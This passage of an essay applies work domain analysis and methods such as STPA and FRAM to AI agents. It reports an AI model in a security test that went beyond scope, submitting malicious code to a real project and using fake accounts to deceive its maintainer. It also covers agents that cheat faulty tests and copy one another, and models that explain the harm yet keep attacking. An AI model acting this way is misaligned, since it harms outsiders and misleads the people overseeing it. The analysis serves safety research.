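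It succeeds only partly in the right-hand column. The office never listed unsafe discharges among its concerns because it had no way of causing them, though the hospital's doctors already had this concern. Before giving an agent new tools, a hospital should look at what neighbouring departments value and add to the hierarchy anything the agent could now affect.

An analyst can also list what the agent may access, instead of trying to list what it can do. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as an AI model plus a "harness", the software that supplies the model with information, carries out its actions and manages its tools and memory. The agent reaches files, applications and people through interfaces, within its permissions. The hospital grants those permissions, so the analyst can copy them from a finite list. Any program the agent writes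 can use only the records the agent may open.

That limits the agent's unlisted abilities, but only loosely. For example, permission to send messages allows the agent to ask a doctor a polite question, but also to pressure a tired doctor repeatedly.

Some work also makes the bottom of the hierarchy hard to fill in, however well the analyst knows the agent. Xu and colleagues call work more "open" when the agent has to discover more of the relevant objects, information, interfaces and rules for itself while working. Booking a transfer in a familiar system is fairly closed, but finding a place for a patient whom no ward will accept is much more open, because nobody can say in advance which systems and people the agent will have to deal with.

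### Where the system ends

With web access, the agent can act outside the hospital. Suppose it finds nursing homes with free rooms and fills in their online enquiry forms to ask whether they will take patients. This could serve the office's purposes well. But the analyst drew the boundary around the hospital, so the hierarchy contains neither the nursing homes nor anything that matters to them.

A security test in July 2026 shows how serious this can be. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set a hacking challenge in which Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions to find out what a model could do if someone misused it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI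 cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, as was normal in the institute's cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

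Suppose that somebody had drawn the test beforehand. The hierarchy might have looked like this invented one:

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Find out how well a model can attack a network |
| Values and priority measures | Maximise realism, minimise harm to outsiders |
| Purpose-related functions | Setting the challenge, recording the model's actions, keeping the test contained |
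| Object-related processes | Imitating a company's computers, reaching the internet, blocking dangerous requests, logging |
| Physical objects | AI model, simulated network, internet connection, safeguards, staff |

An analyst who asked what would happen if each node failed would have found a useful warning. If "keeping the test contained" failed, outsiders could suffer. Following the links down from that node, the analyst would see that switching off the safeguards removes one means of containment, and that the internet connection, included for realism, makes containment harder.

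These entries are easy to write with hindsight, though. An analyst who took the simulated network to be the whole system might have left containment out. Even this drawing contains no software maintainer, and nothing in it suggests that the model would invent people to influence one. The institute could have learned from the drawing that the test was open, but not whom the model would approach or how.

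The agent may also have a different idea of where the system ends. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often described its real targets as simulated, and so as part of the exercise, and that its reasons for this were frequently invalid.

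One reply is to draw the boundary around everything the agent can reach, whether or not anyone expects it to go there. No analyst could finish doing this for an agent with open internet access, so the practical course is to restrict what the agent can reach until the analyst can. UK AISI has moved in this direction. It says it has done extensive work on the security of its test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. A missing connection stops a careless agent, a deceptive one and a human intruder alike, so the main defence of WDA holds completely here.

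Ten human factors researchers made related points in 2023, when they separately answered the same three questions about AGI: what its main risks are, which ideas from human factors matter most, and how the field can help. Their answers are opinions, but several of the researchers know CWA well. Stanton, of the University of Southampton, thought the danger would depend on how connected an AGI was as well as how intelligent, and that even a superintelligent machine might not be a problem in a system with no connections to others.

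Hancock, of the University of Central Florida, expected AGI to work within its constraints but also try to alter them. This is awkward for work domain analysis, which starts from constraints. One constraint on the software project in the July incident was that the maintainer had to approve any change. The fake accounts were an attempt to get that approval by deceit.

The main defence of WDA therefore works differently for causal and intentional constraints. A causal constraint, such as a missing network connection, limits what any agent can do. An intentional constraint, such as a rule or a value, limits only an agent that respects it, though we can still use it to judge whether an action was acceptable. Staff usually respect the rules at work, out of conscience, habit or fear of dismissal, so analysts of human workplaces could treat both kinds as limits on action. For each intentional constraint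 on an AI agent, the analyst should ask what would happen if the agent ignored it.

### Purposes that nobody gave the agent

The top level of the hierarchy lists the system's purposes. Training may have given the agent other purposes, such as finishing a task by any means, and analysts can't include these in the hierarchy unless somebody discovers them.

Analysts of human workplaces learn much of what people value by interviewing them. Järviniemi and colleagues in effect tested whether an interview would have worked with Mythos 5.

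They took the run in which the model attacked the software project and stopped it just before the attack. At that point the model was working from a summary of its earlier actions, and they added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator responding to its actions so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

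It took about four edits for the model to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. The edits had much less effect on its actions. With 16 edits in the summary, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

An analyst who had interviewed Mythos 5 would have recorded the right values but mispredicted its behaviour. Six of the seven models that the researchers tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would be harmed. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. They suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks,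 but they did not test this explanation.

Observation is a better source than interviews, so analysts should check the hierarchy against what the agent does and give less weight to its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an agent's invalid reasons could persuade a monitor (a person or program watching for misbehaviour) that nothing is wrong.

A WDA hierarchy is meant to show a hospital's purposes and leave out the private aims of the people and agents who work there. A bed manager may want to go home on time, for example, but nobody adds this to the hospital's purposes. The stated purposes are worth including because the hospital can use them to tell when an agent has gone wrong. But leaving out private aims matters more for agents than for bed managers, whose wants the hospital knows from long experience and can plan around. The hospital has much less experience of agents,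 and a new version of the same agent may behave differently.

In the 2023 paper, Baber suggested using the second level of the hierarchy, values and priority measures, to capture the human values that matter in a particular setting. He contrasted this with a common view of alignment, in which people express their values as a utility, a number to maximise, and a machine is aligned if its actions serve the same utility. His example of an extreme failure of this approach was Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paper clips. He thought that writing better utilities might only start an arms race between people's utilities and the machine's. He argued that having the machine infer utilities from people's behaviour would not help either, because this still assumes that human values are clear and consistent enough to express as utilities. He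 preferred to judge actions by their consequences in each case, through discussion with the people concerned.

The hierarchy suits this view because it lists values without weighing them, but they must still be weighed when a decision is made. The agent could not have worked out from a list containing both "minimise waiting" and "minimise moves between wards" whether to make the 2 a.m. transfer. A bed manager would decide case by case, much as Baber recommends. An agent that handles 60 bookings a day will also decide each time, by some rule or habit that the hierarchy doesn't contain. The hospital can discuss a sample of those decisions with staff and patients, but it can't discuss them all before the agent acts.

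### Time, probability and feedback

The hierarchy does not show how often an agent makes mistakes, because a link records only that the agent can book a transfer. Suppose two agents each book 60 transfers a day. If the first makes a mistake in one booking out of 1,000, the hospital will see an error about every 17 days. If the second makes a mistake in one out of 20, the hospital will see three a day. The hospital should keep the first agent and withdraw the second, but the hierarchy is the same for both.

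The hierarchy also cannot show a result that changes its own causes. If the agent fills beds faster, the emergency department can admit people faster, and the cleaners fall behind. The agent then moves patients between wards to free the clean rooms, which leaves more rooms to clean. Each step might appear on the drawing as a link. But the path-counting arithmetic runs only from objects up to purposes, so it cannot represent a loop in which the morning's transfers determine the afternoon's supply of beds.

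The notation of Xu and colleagues makes plain what is missing. They write a piece of agent work as

(*T*, *E*<sub>0</sub>) → (*τ*<sub>0:*t*</sub>, *E*<sub>*t*</sub>, *O*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Suppose an agent is given a task *T*, with its goal, limits and permissions, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the state of the files, records and applications at the start. By time *t*, the agent has produced a sequence of actions and feedback (*τ*), a changed set of files and records (*E*<sub>*t*</sub>) and some results (*O*<sub>*t*</sub>). A hierarchy describes much of *T* and *E*<sub>0</sub>. It does not describe *τ*, and it becomes inaccurate if *E*<sub>*t*</sub> contains tools that *E*<sub>0</sub> did not.

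The hierarchy's limits matter more as agents take on longer jobs. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result from work that remains its responsibility through later stages and events. Booking one transfer on request is the first kind of work, while keeping enough isolation rooms free all winter is the second. An agent's success at the second kind depends largely on how it responds to events along the way.

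Naikar and her colleagues could fairly reply that WDA is static by design, and that the later phases of CWA and other methods can add situations, decisions, rates and loops. This answer is sound if the analyst actually uses those methods and the diagram stays valid long enough to be useful.

McLean wrote in 2023 that most human factors methods describe a system at one point in time and often take a long time to apply, while an AGI might learn and improve itself quickly. He thought the methods would have to become more dynamic or be combined with computer simulations. He also suspected that methods built on hierarchies would suit future systems badly, because those systems would be more like networks. His example was STAMP, a safety method in which higher levels of an organisation control lower ones. The levels of an abstraction hierarchy are instead different descriptions of one system, and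 none controls another, but his concern about speed still applies.

Naikar and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that CWA could take even experts a lot of time and effort. Miller and Feigh spent about two years modelling spacewalks. An agent can write itself a tool in minutes, so a full analysis could be out of date before anyone has reviewed it.

The levels go out of date at different rates, however. Purposes and values take the most interviewing and change the least, so a hospital could analyse them properly once and review them occasionally. It could update the processes and objects from the agent's permissions and activity log, perhaps every week. Carden, another of the ten, suggested using AI systems to cope with the volume of analysis. An AI could plausibly draft the lower levels from a log, though a person should check the result, particularly if the agent being analysed uses the same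 model.

### Agents that copy one another

If a hospital has several agents and the analyst lists them all as physical objects, they appear on the bottom level of the hierarchy with no lines between them. The hierarchy therefore cannot show that one agent changes what another does.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its individual parts, because it comes from their interaction. Good behaviour by each part does not guarantee a good result for the whole. In the paper's imagined electricity grid, the risks include herding, where trading agents follow one another. An analyst who examined the grid one entry in the hierarchy at a time could easily miss this herding.

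*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) measured such an effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests for checking its code was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the answer needed to pass it.

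In many of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually carried a label saying whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several experiments with the same AI model:

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
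| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A hierarchy of this programming team, drawn beforehand, would have revealed the temptation to cheat. Its purpose would be working software, and its values would include passing the tests and obeying the rule against tricks. Its functions would be writing, checking and sharing code, and its objects would include the agents, the test file and the shared record. An analyst breaking the "test file" node would ask what happens if a test is wrong, and would find that correct code fails and that an agent can pass the tests only by violating the rule.

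The hierarchy would not have shown that an agent's response depends on what its teammates did. The drawings for the last three situations in the table are almost identical, with the same agents, tests, rule and record. The situations differ mainly in what the record contains, yet the share of agents that cheated ranged from 4% to 94%.

What agents had seen earlier also affected whether they cheated. Some agents saw a record containing an accepted cheat, then moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Both groups faced the same second problem, so a hierarchy of that problem would be identical for both and would not show this difference.

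Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the round after its first cheat, 11% of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The figure was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. All of these networks would look the same in a hierarchy, regardless of which agents were neighbours.

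WDA does not claim to predict behaviour, so a defender can say that it should not be judged by whether it predicts the results of the experiments. The drawing would still have helped with prevention by showing that every agent depended on the shared record and that acceptance depended on a test that might be wrong. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes further tests that the agents cannot see, which in effect repairs the link between the test and the purpose. Warnings from honest agents also limited cheating in the large networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. But after the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

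The kind of agent also made a great difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A hierarchy for a team of these agents would be the same as for a team of the others. Much of what the hospital would need to know therefore depends on the agent, and the hospital could learn it only from experiments with that agent.

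In the hospital, each ward might have its own agent, with all the agents reading a common log. One agent might mark a room as clean while the cleaner is still in it. If the booking system accepts the entry, the other agents could see that this frees rooms sooner and copy it. The hospital could prevent this by letting only the cleaners mark a room as clean, a limit that holds whatever the agents learn from one another. It is hard to guess how quickly the habit would spread without that limit, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test.

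### Will the method still be needed?

Read, who helped study the imagined combat aircraft, wrote in 2023 that many traditional human factors concepts could become redundant once AGI was superintelligent and everywhere. People would probably be unable to monitor or control it through displays they had designed, and the AGI might design the displays itself. She expected broader ideas to matter more, such as designing technology and social institutions together, and treating people as assets and technology as a tool to assist them.

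If she is right, the display experiments, which supply the best evidence for the hierarchy, would be much less relevant. The upper levels would matter more, because somebody would still have to say what the system is for. A hospital that let an agent design the bed managers' screens could use the hierarchy as a specification and check that each value and function appears on the screens. But the managers would have to trust figures that come from the agent they are supervising.

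Burns was more confident, and thought that work analysis, function allocation and research on levels of automation would remain relevant to AGI. She also thought human factors had an advantage because its methods were solid and would extend to the new technology. Her view has since gained some support, because the hierarchy's upper levels apply to agents with little change. But the July incident and Vaid's experiments show that the methods do not extend to agents automatically.

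Two of the ten doubted the premise. Nancy Cooke, of Arizona State University, did not believe that AGI was possible and saw little point in copying human abilities. She preferred narrow AI that does one job well. She wrote that a dog may be good at finding drugs or at finding bombs, but not both, and that a single-purpose machine can be reliable enough to trust. Cummings, who had objected much earlier to using WDA on revolutionary systems, was more worried that people thought AGI had already arrived or was a few years away. She considered ChatGPT brittle, often wrong and plainly narrow.

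AI has since become more general than either of them expected. Xu and colleagues report that people already delegate software engineering, office work, business operations and scientific research to agents, and that the leading agents can support jobs lasting several days. Their abilities do not fit on a short list, and this causes trouble for the hierarchy.

Cooke's advice is still useful. An analyst can list all the processes of an agent that does one job, so a hospital that wants a dependable drawing can buy a narrower agent or give a general one three tools instead of six. The hospital would then lose the discharge forecasts and anything else the agent might have invented.

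Cummings's main worry was that people trust machines too much, as did the drivers who climbed into the back seat because their car had driven itself for a while. That worry still applies to more capable agents. When asked, Mythos 5 could explain why an attack would be wrong, and a supervisor who heard that explanation might well have stopped watching it.

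## Which other methods supply what the hierarchy leaves out?

A supervisor who monitors the agent still needs to know who can stop it, how quickly, and what it tends to do. An abstraction hierarchy contains little of this information, but other methods cover it, and analysts can start most of them from a finished hierarchy.

### Control and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It represents a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps:

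1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command in turn and look for unsafe control actions, meaning ways in which giving or withholding it could cause a hazard.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe actions and hazards could come about.

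The hierarchy helps with the first step, because an analyst can turn each value round to get a loss. In the fictional bed-management office, "minimise infection risk" becomes "a patient catches an infection". The control structure is new information. It might show that the agent books transfers, that a bed manager can cancel them, and that the manager learns about them from a list. The analyst then considers four ways in which the manager's power to cancel could go wrong:

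| Type of unsafe control action | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The manager doesn't cancel a move that puts an infectious patient in a shared room |
| Giving the command | The manager cancels a move that a patient urgently needs |
| Wrong time or order | The manager cancels after the porter has left with the patient |
| Wrong duration | The manager pauses all transfers during a fault and restarts them too late |

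A hierarchy would show only that managers are one means of controlling transfers.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two other methods to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Using one of these methods, a relative of STPA that looks for missing controllers in published plans, they found a named controller who could expand an AI system's deployment but none who could reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that real companies may have such a person without saying so. But an analyst who had listed "controlling deployment" as a function and linked it to "staff" would probably have missed the gap.

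Unlike the hierarchy, STPA can represent goals that nobody gave the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an AI agent that flags conversations for people to screen. In one scenario, the agent has developed a separate goal of learning from the internet and from agents in other systems. STPA can include such a goal as one possible cause of an unsafe action, but the analyst still has to think of it.

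An analyst can then turn the results into rules that software enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to the user's colleagues. Because the user values privacy, this leak counts as a loss, and the resulting rule is that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. Separate software would check every use of a tool before it happened, blocking some actions, requiring others, allowing safe ones and asking the user about the rest.

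Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, where a program checked every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software for a working agent. They also limited the approach to agents with one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. STPA therefore has the same difficulty as the hierarchy in handling open-ended capabilities. Its results also depend on the analyst, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents.

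### Variation that spreads

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with accidents in which nobody gives a wrong command and nothing breaks. The analyst describes each function by six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, time and controls. The output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another. In the hospital, "cleaning a room" produces a clean room, which is a precondition for "transferring a patient". If cleaning runs a little late and the porters start a little early, each variation may be normal, but together they can leave a patient waiting in a corridor.

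FRAM can take its functions from the hierarchy. It adds the connections between functions on the same level and describes how each function varies from day to day.

Jatobá, Bellas and colleagues (2022) combined the hierarchy with FRAM in *Unveiling conflicting strategies in the Brazilian response to COVID-19*. Their main source was the final report of a Senate commission that had investigated the federal government's actions. They began with a hierarchy of the part of the public health system that dealt with the pandemic, using the older labels for its levels. It had five abstract functions, including managing infections and preventing an economic downturn. The levels below had 10 generalised functions, such as vaccinating and communicating, and 21 physical functions. They then turned the lower levels into FRAM functions and their aspects.

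In the FRAM model, most of the system depended on three functions: allocating money and supplies, issuing legislation, and communicating with the population. Jatobá and colleagues traced what happened to each. For allocation, they added the function of delaying negotiations with vaccine suppliers, which no health planner would have listed. The delay held back vaccine purchases and affected the people organising vaccination, whose schedule became confused and who sometimes had no syringes or the wrong ones. Federal messages against social distancing competed with health officials' messages in favour of it. The researchers also marked variation that helped, such as some state and city governments acting on their own when central coordination failed.

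The hierarchy already included controlling infections and protecting the economy as aims, so an analyst could have seen that they might conflict. FRAM added an explanation of how the conflict caused harm, and showed that some functions existed only to restrict the results of others. However, the commission had already described much of the conflict, and the researchers did not compare the combination with FRAM alone. An analyst of a future system would also have no commission report to draw on, and would have to guess how each function will vary.

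*Performance Analysis Technique* (2026) combines the hierarchy with a form of task analysis, rather than FRAM, to compare written procedures with what workers do in industries such as oil and gas. FRAM is attractive for AI agents mainly because it can represent slow decline. Carlucci and colleagues used it to examine how ordinary variation in daily work could gradually weaken the safeguards around a coding agent. In the hospital, nurses might approve night moves a little faster each month because the agent is usually right, until their approval is no longer a real check.

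### Change over time

An analyst can write a simulation to find out how large an effect becomes. In an agent-based simulation, "agents" are simulated actors of any kind, including patients, cleaners and AI agents. The program applies each actor's rules step by step and records what happens to the whole system.

A much simpler calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose that 18 patients go home each day, each leaving a room to clean, and the cleaners can clean 20 rooms a day. For every room still waiting from the day before, the AI agent moves one extra patient, which leaves one more room to clean. If *D* rooms are waiting today, the number tomorrow is

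*D* + 18 + *D* − 20 = 2*D* − 2, or zero if that is negative.

If one room is waiting on Monday, none will be waiting on Tuesday. If three are waiting on Monday, the number rises to 4, 6, 10 and then 18 by Friday.

The hierarchy supplies the rooms, the cleaners and the values to measure, but not the agent's rule, which strongly affects the result. If the agent made just one extra move for every ten waiting rooms, the backlog would grow only if it started above 20.

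Researchers can avoid inventing such rules by putting real AI models in the simulation. Darius and colleagues describe a simulated social network in which every user was an AI agent. The agents formed echo chambers, groups that gather around certain information and oppose other groups, even though no algorithm recommended posts. A programmer writing the agents' rules by hand might not have included any that would lead to them.

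### What the agent does

The most direct way to learn an agent's habits is to test it, and the hierarchy can help testers choose which situations to test. For example, they can check whether the agent serves one of the bed-management office's values at the expense of another. They could run the agent in a copy of the hospital's software where the quickest way to reduce waiting is to move a sleeping patient, and count how often it moves the patient.

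They should repeat the tests whenever the agent gets a new tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers often treat tools as a neutral addition to an agent's abilities, although access to tools may change how safely the agent behaves.

An agent can also complete a test without errors and still have a high error rate. Suppose it makes no bad transfers in 100 independent runs. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3%. At 60 bookings a day, a 3% error rate would mean almost two bad transfers daily. To be equally confident that the agent would average fewer than one a week, the hospital would need about 1,260 runs without an error. That conclusion would hold only if the real work resembled the test and the agent behaved the same way whether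 or not it detected signs of a test.

Tests of the agent cannot show whether a manager would see a bad transfer in time to stop it. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests of models with hazard analysis of the whole system, and checking over time that the controls still work.

### Notations made for AI agents

Some researchers have started with AI agents instead of adapting an older method. Darius and colleagues devised a graphical notation called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for humans, deterministic agents (which behave predictably), and probabilistic agents (such as AI models). Different lines show whether one agent informs another, communicates with it, or coordinates with it by changing something in their surroundings, as traffic lights coordinate cars. Other symbols mark what triggers the system and what effects it has.

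Agentology also has process diagrams, in which solid arrows show the order of events and dashed arrows show feedback that strengthens or weakens an earlier process. The lower part shows individual agents' actions, and the upper part shows the patterns that emerge from them. The hospital could use such a diagram to show ward agents copying one another's entries in a shared log.

In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) proposes an "agentic job description" with five parts: the agent's mission, its workplace, the scope of its authority, the information it needs, and the method for checking its results. Park applies this to a business travel assistant and to an agent that supervises industrial equipment. The equipment agent, for example, may stop a machine in an emergency but may not restart it without permission.

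The two notations compare with the hierarchy as follows:

| Level of the hierarchy | Agentology | Agentic job description |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Intended effects | Mission |
| Values and priority measures | No symbol | Sometimes part of the mission |
| Purpose-related functions | Labels on tasks and processes | Duties listed under scope |
| Object-related processes | Notes attached to agents | Capabilities of the agent's tools |
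| Physical objects | Agents and subsystems | Workplace |
| Outside the five levels | Communication and feedback | Memory, and evidence that the work is done |

Neither notation has a separate level for values, so an analyst could easily overlook a conflict between them, such as between shorter waits and fewer moves. The hierarchy would be a good source for both the mission and the limits on the agent's authority.

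Park's description of the workplace also fits WDA well. He distinguishes causal parts, which respond predictably to commands, from "biddable" parts, mainly people, who can refuse. This resembles WDA's distinction between causal and intentional constraints, but it leads to practical instructions for the agent. After using a booking system, the agent should check that the booking exists. When it needs a nurse's agreement, it should make a proposal and wait for an answer.

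The agent then repeatedly acts, verifies the result and refines its knowledge. Park gives a formula that he says proves this loop brings the agent ever closer to meeting its requirements, but the formula assumes that the checks are right. If the hospital checks only that each patient reached the assigned bed, the 2 a.m. transfer counts as a success, and the agent will store it as an example to follow. Park worked out his two cases on paper and is looking for partners to test the approach in practice.

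### Can language models keep the analysis current?

Using several methods takes longer than using one, and the agent may change before the analyst has finished. STPA in particular grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, draft these for an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the STPA handbook. The losses, hazards and control structure were already in the handbook. People familiar with STPA rated the drafts:

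| Draft | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

These figures probably overstate the model's performance. The handbook is public, so the model may have seen the example in training, as the researchers acknowledge. The raters also seem to have been generous. The prompt included some hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned these. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a satellite failing to collect scientific data, which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The study also did not measure how many important hazards the model missed.

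*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, raises the more basic doubt that a person may already need to be able to write the right hazards to get them from the model. If so, using a language model still requires an expert and only saves them some typing.

*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, on a more demanding task. The model had to invent two accidents in which a tube ruptures in a nuclear plant's steam generator, then assess what errors operators might make, using a method from the US nuclear regulator. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

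The model knew a lot about nuclear plants, and its accidents were technically coherent. But it made several mistakes in applying the method:

- It skipped required steps, including the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis.
- It divided the operators' work too finely, treating actions as separate that analysts normally assess together.
- It mixed in terms from other methods.
- It named the "dominant" failures before anyone had calculated any probabilities.

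Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that the analysis was unsuitable for safety-critical use, though such models could help with scenarios and early ideas.

Software can prevent some of these mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or give a reason why it doesn't apply. The tool worked with models from five companies and produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model still drafts the control structure freely, and the tool creates no slots for any controller the model omits.

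Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself, to test whether it would identify the safety principles they had set for it. A strong pair of models found 26 of the 29 principles, and a weaker pair found 15. Better models should therefore produce better drafts, and models from late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. They also report that one promising early result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings, so a single impressive draft is weak evidence.

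Experts still add something in the other studies. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured AI assistant took experts less effort than traditional workshops but produced a less complete list of hazards than experts did alone. *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models* (Slater, 2025) shows a language model turning plain descriptions into FRAM diagrams within seconds, but does not compare them with experts' diagrams. In its example of a ferry leaving port, the crew must drop the moorings before they can close the bow doors. An expert would want to question that order, because a ferry that sails with its bow doors open can flood.

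Nobody appears to have published a direct test of language models drafting abstraction hierarchies. Judging by the results for other methods, a model that mixes terms from different methods could easily mix the two sets of labels for the levels, or list task steps as functions. Software could require the model to answer "how" and "why" for every entry, much as Tetteh and colleagues' tool requires it to fill every slot. This would catch missing links, but not a value the model had never listed.

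Checking the drafts is likely to take longer than producing them. If an expert spends one minute on each of the 400 items in the small STPA example, the review takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Updates are quicker because the expert only checks what changed. A new tool for the hospital's agent adds one process to the hierarchy, and the expert has to check its links to four functions and a few objects. In STPA, one new control action can add as many as 4 unsafe control actions and 16 loss scenarios, which take about 20 minutes to check. A hospital could manage that every week. If the agent wrote itself ten new tools a day, the STPA review alone would take more than three hours daily, and it would be better for the hospital to limit how many tools the agent may keep.
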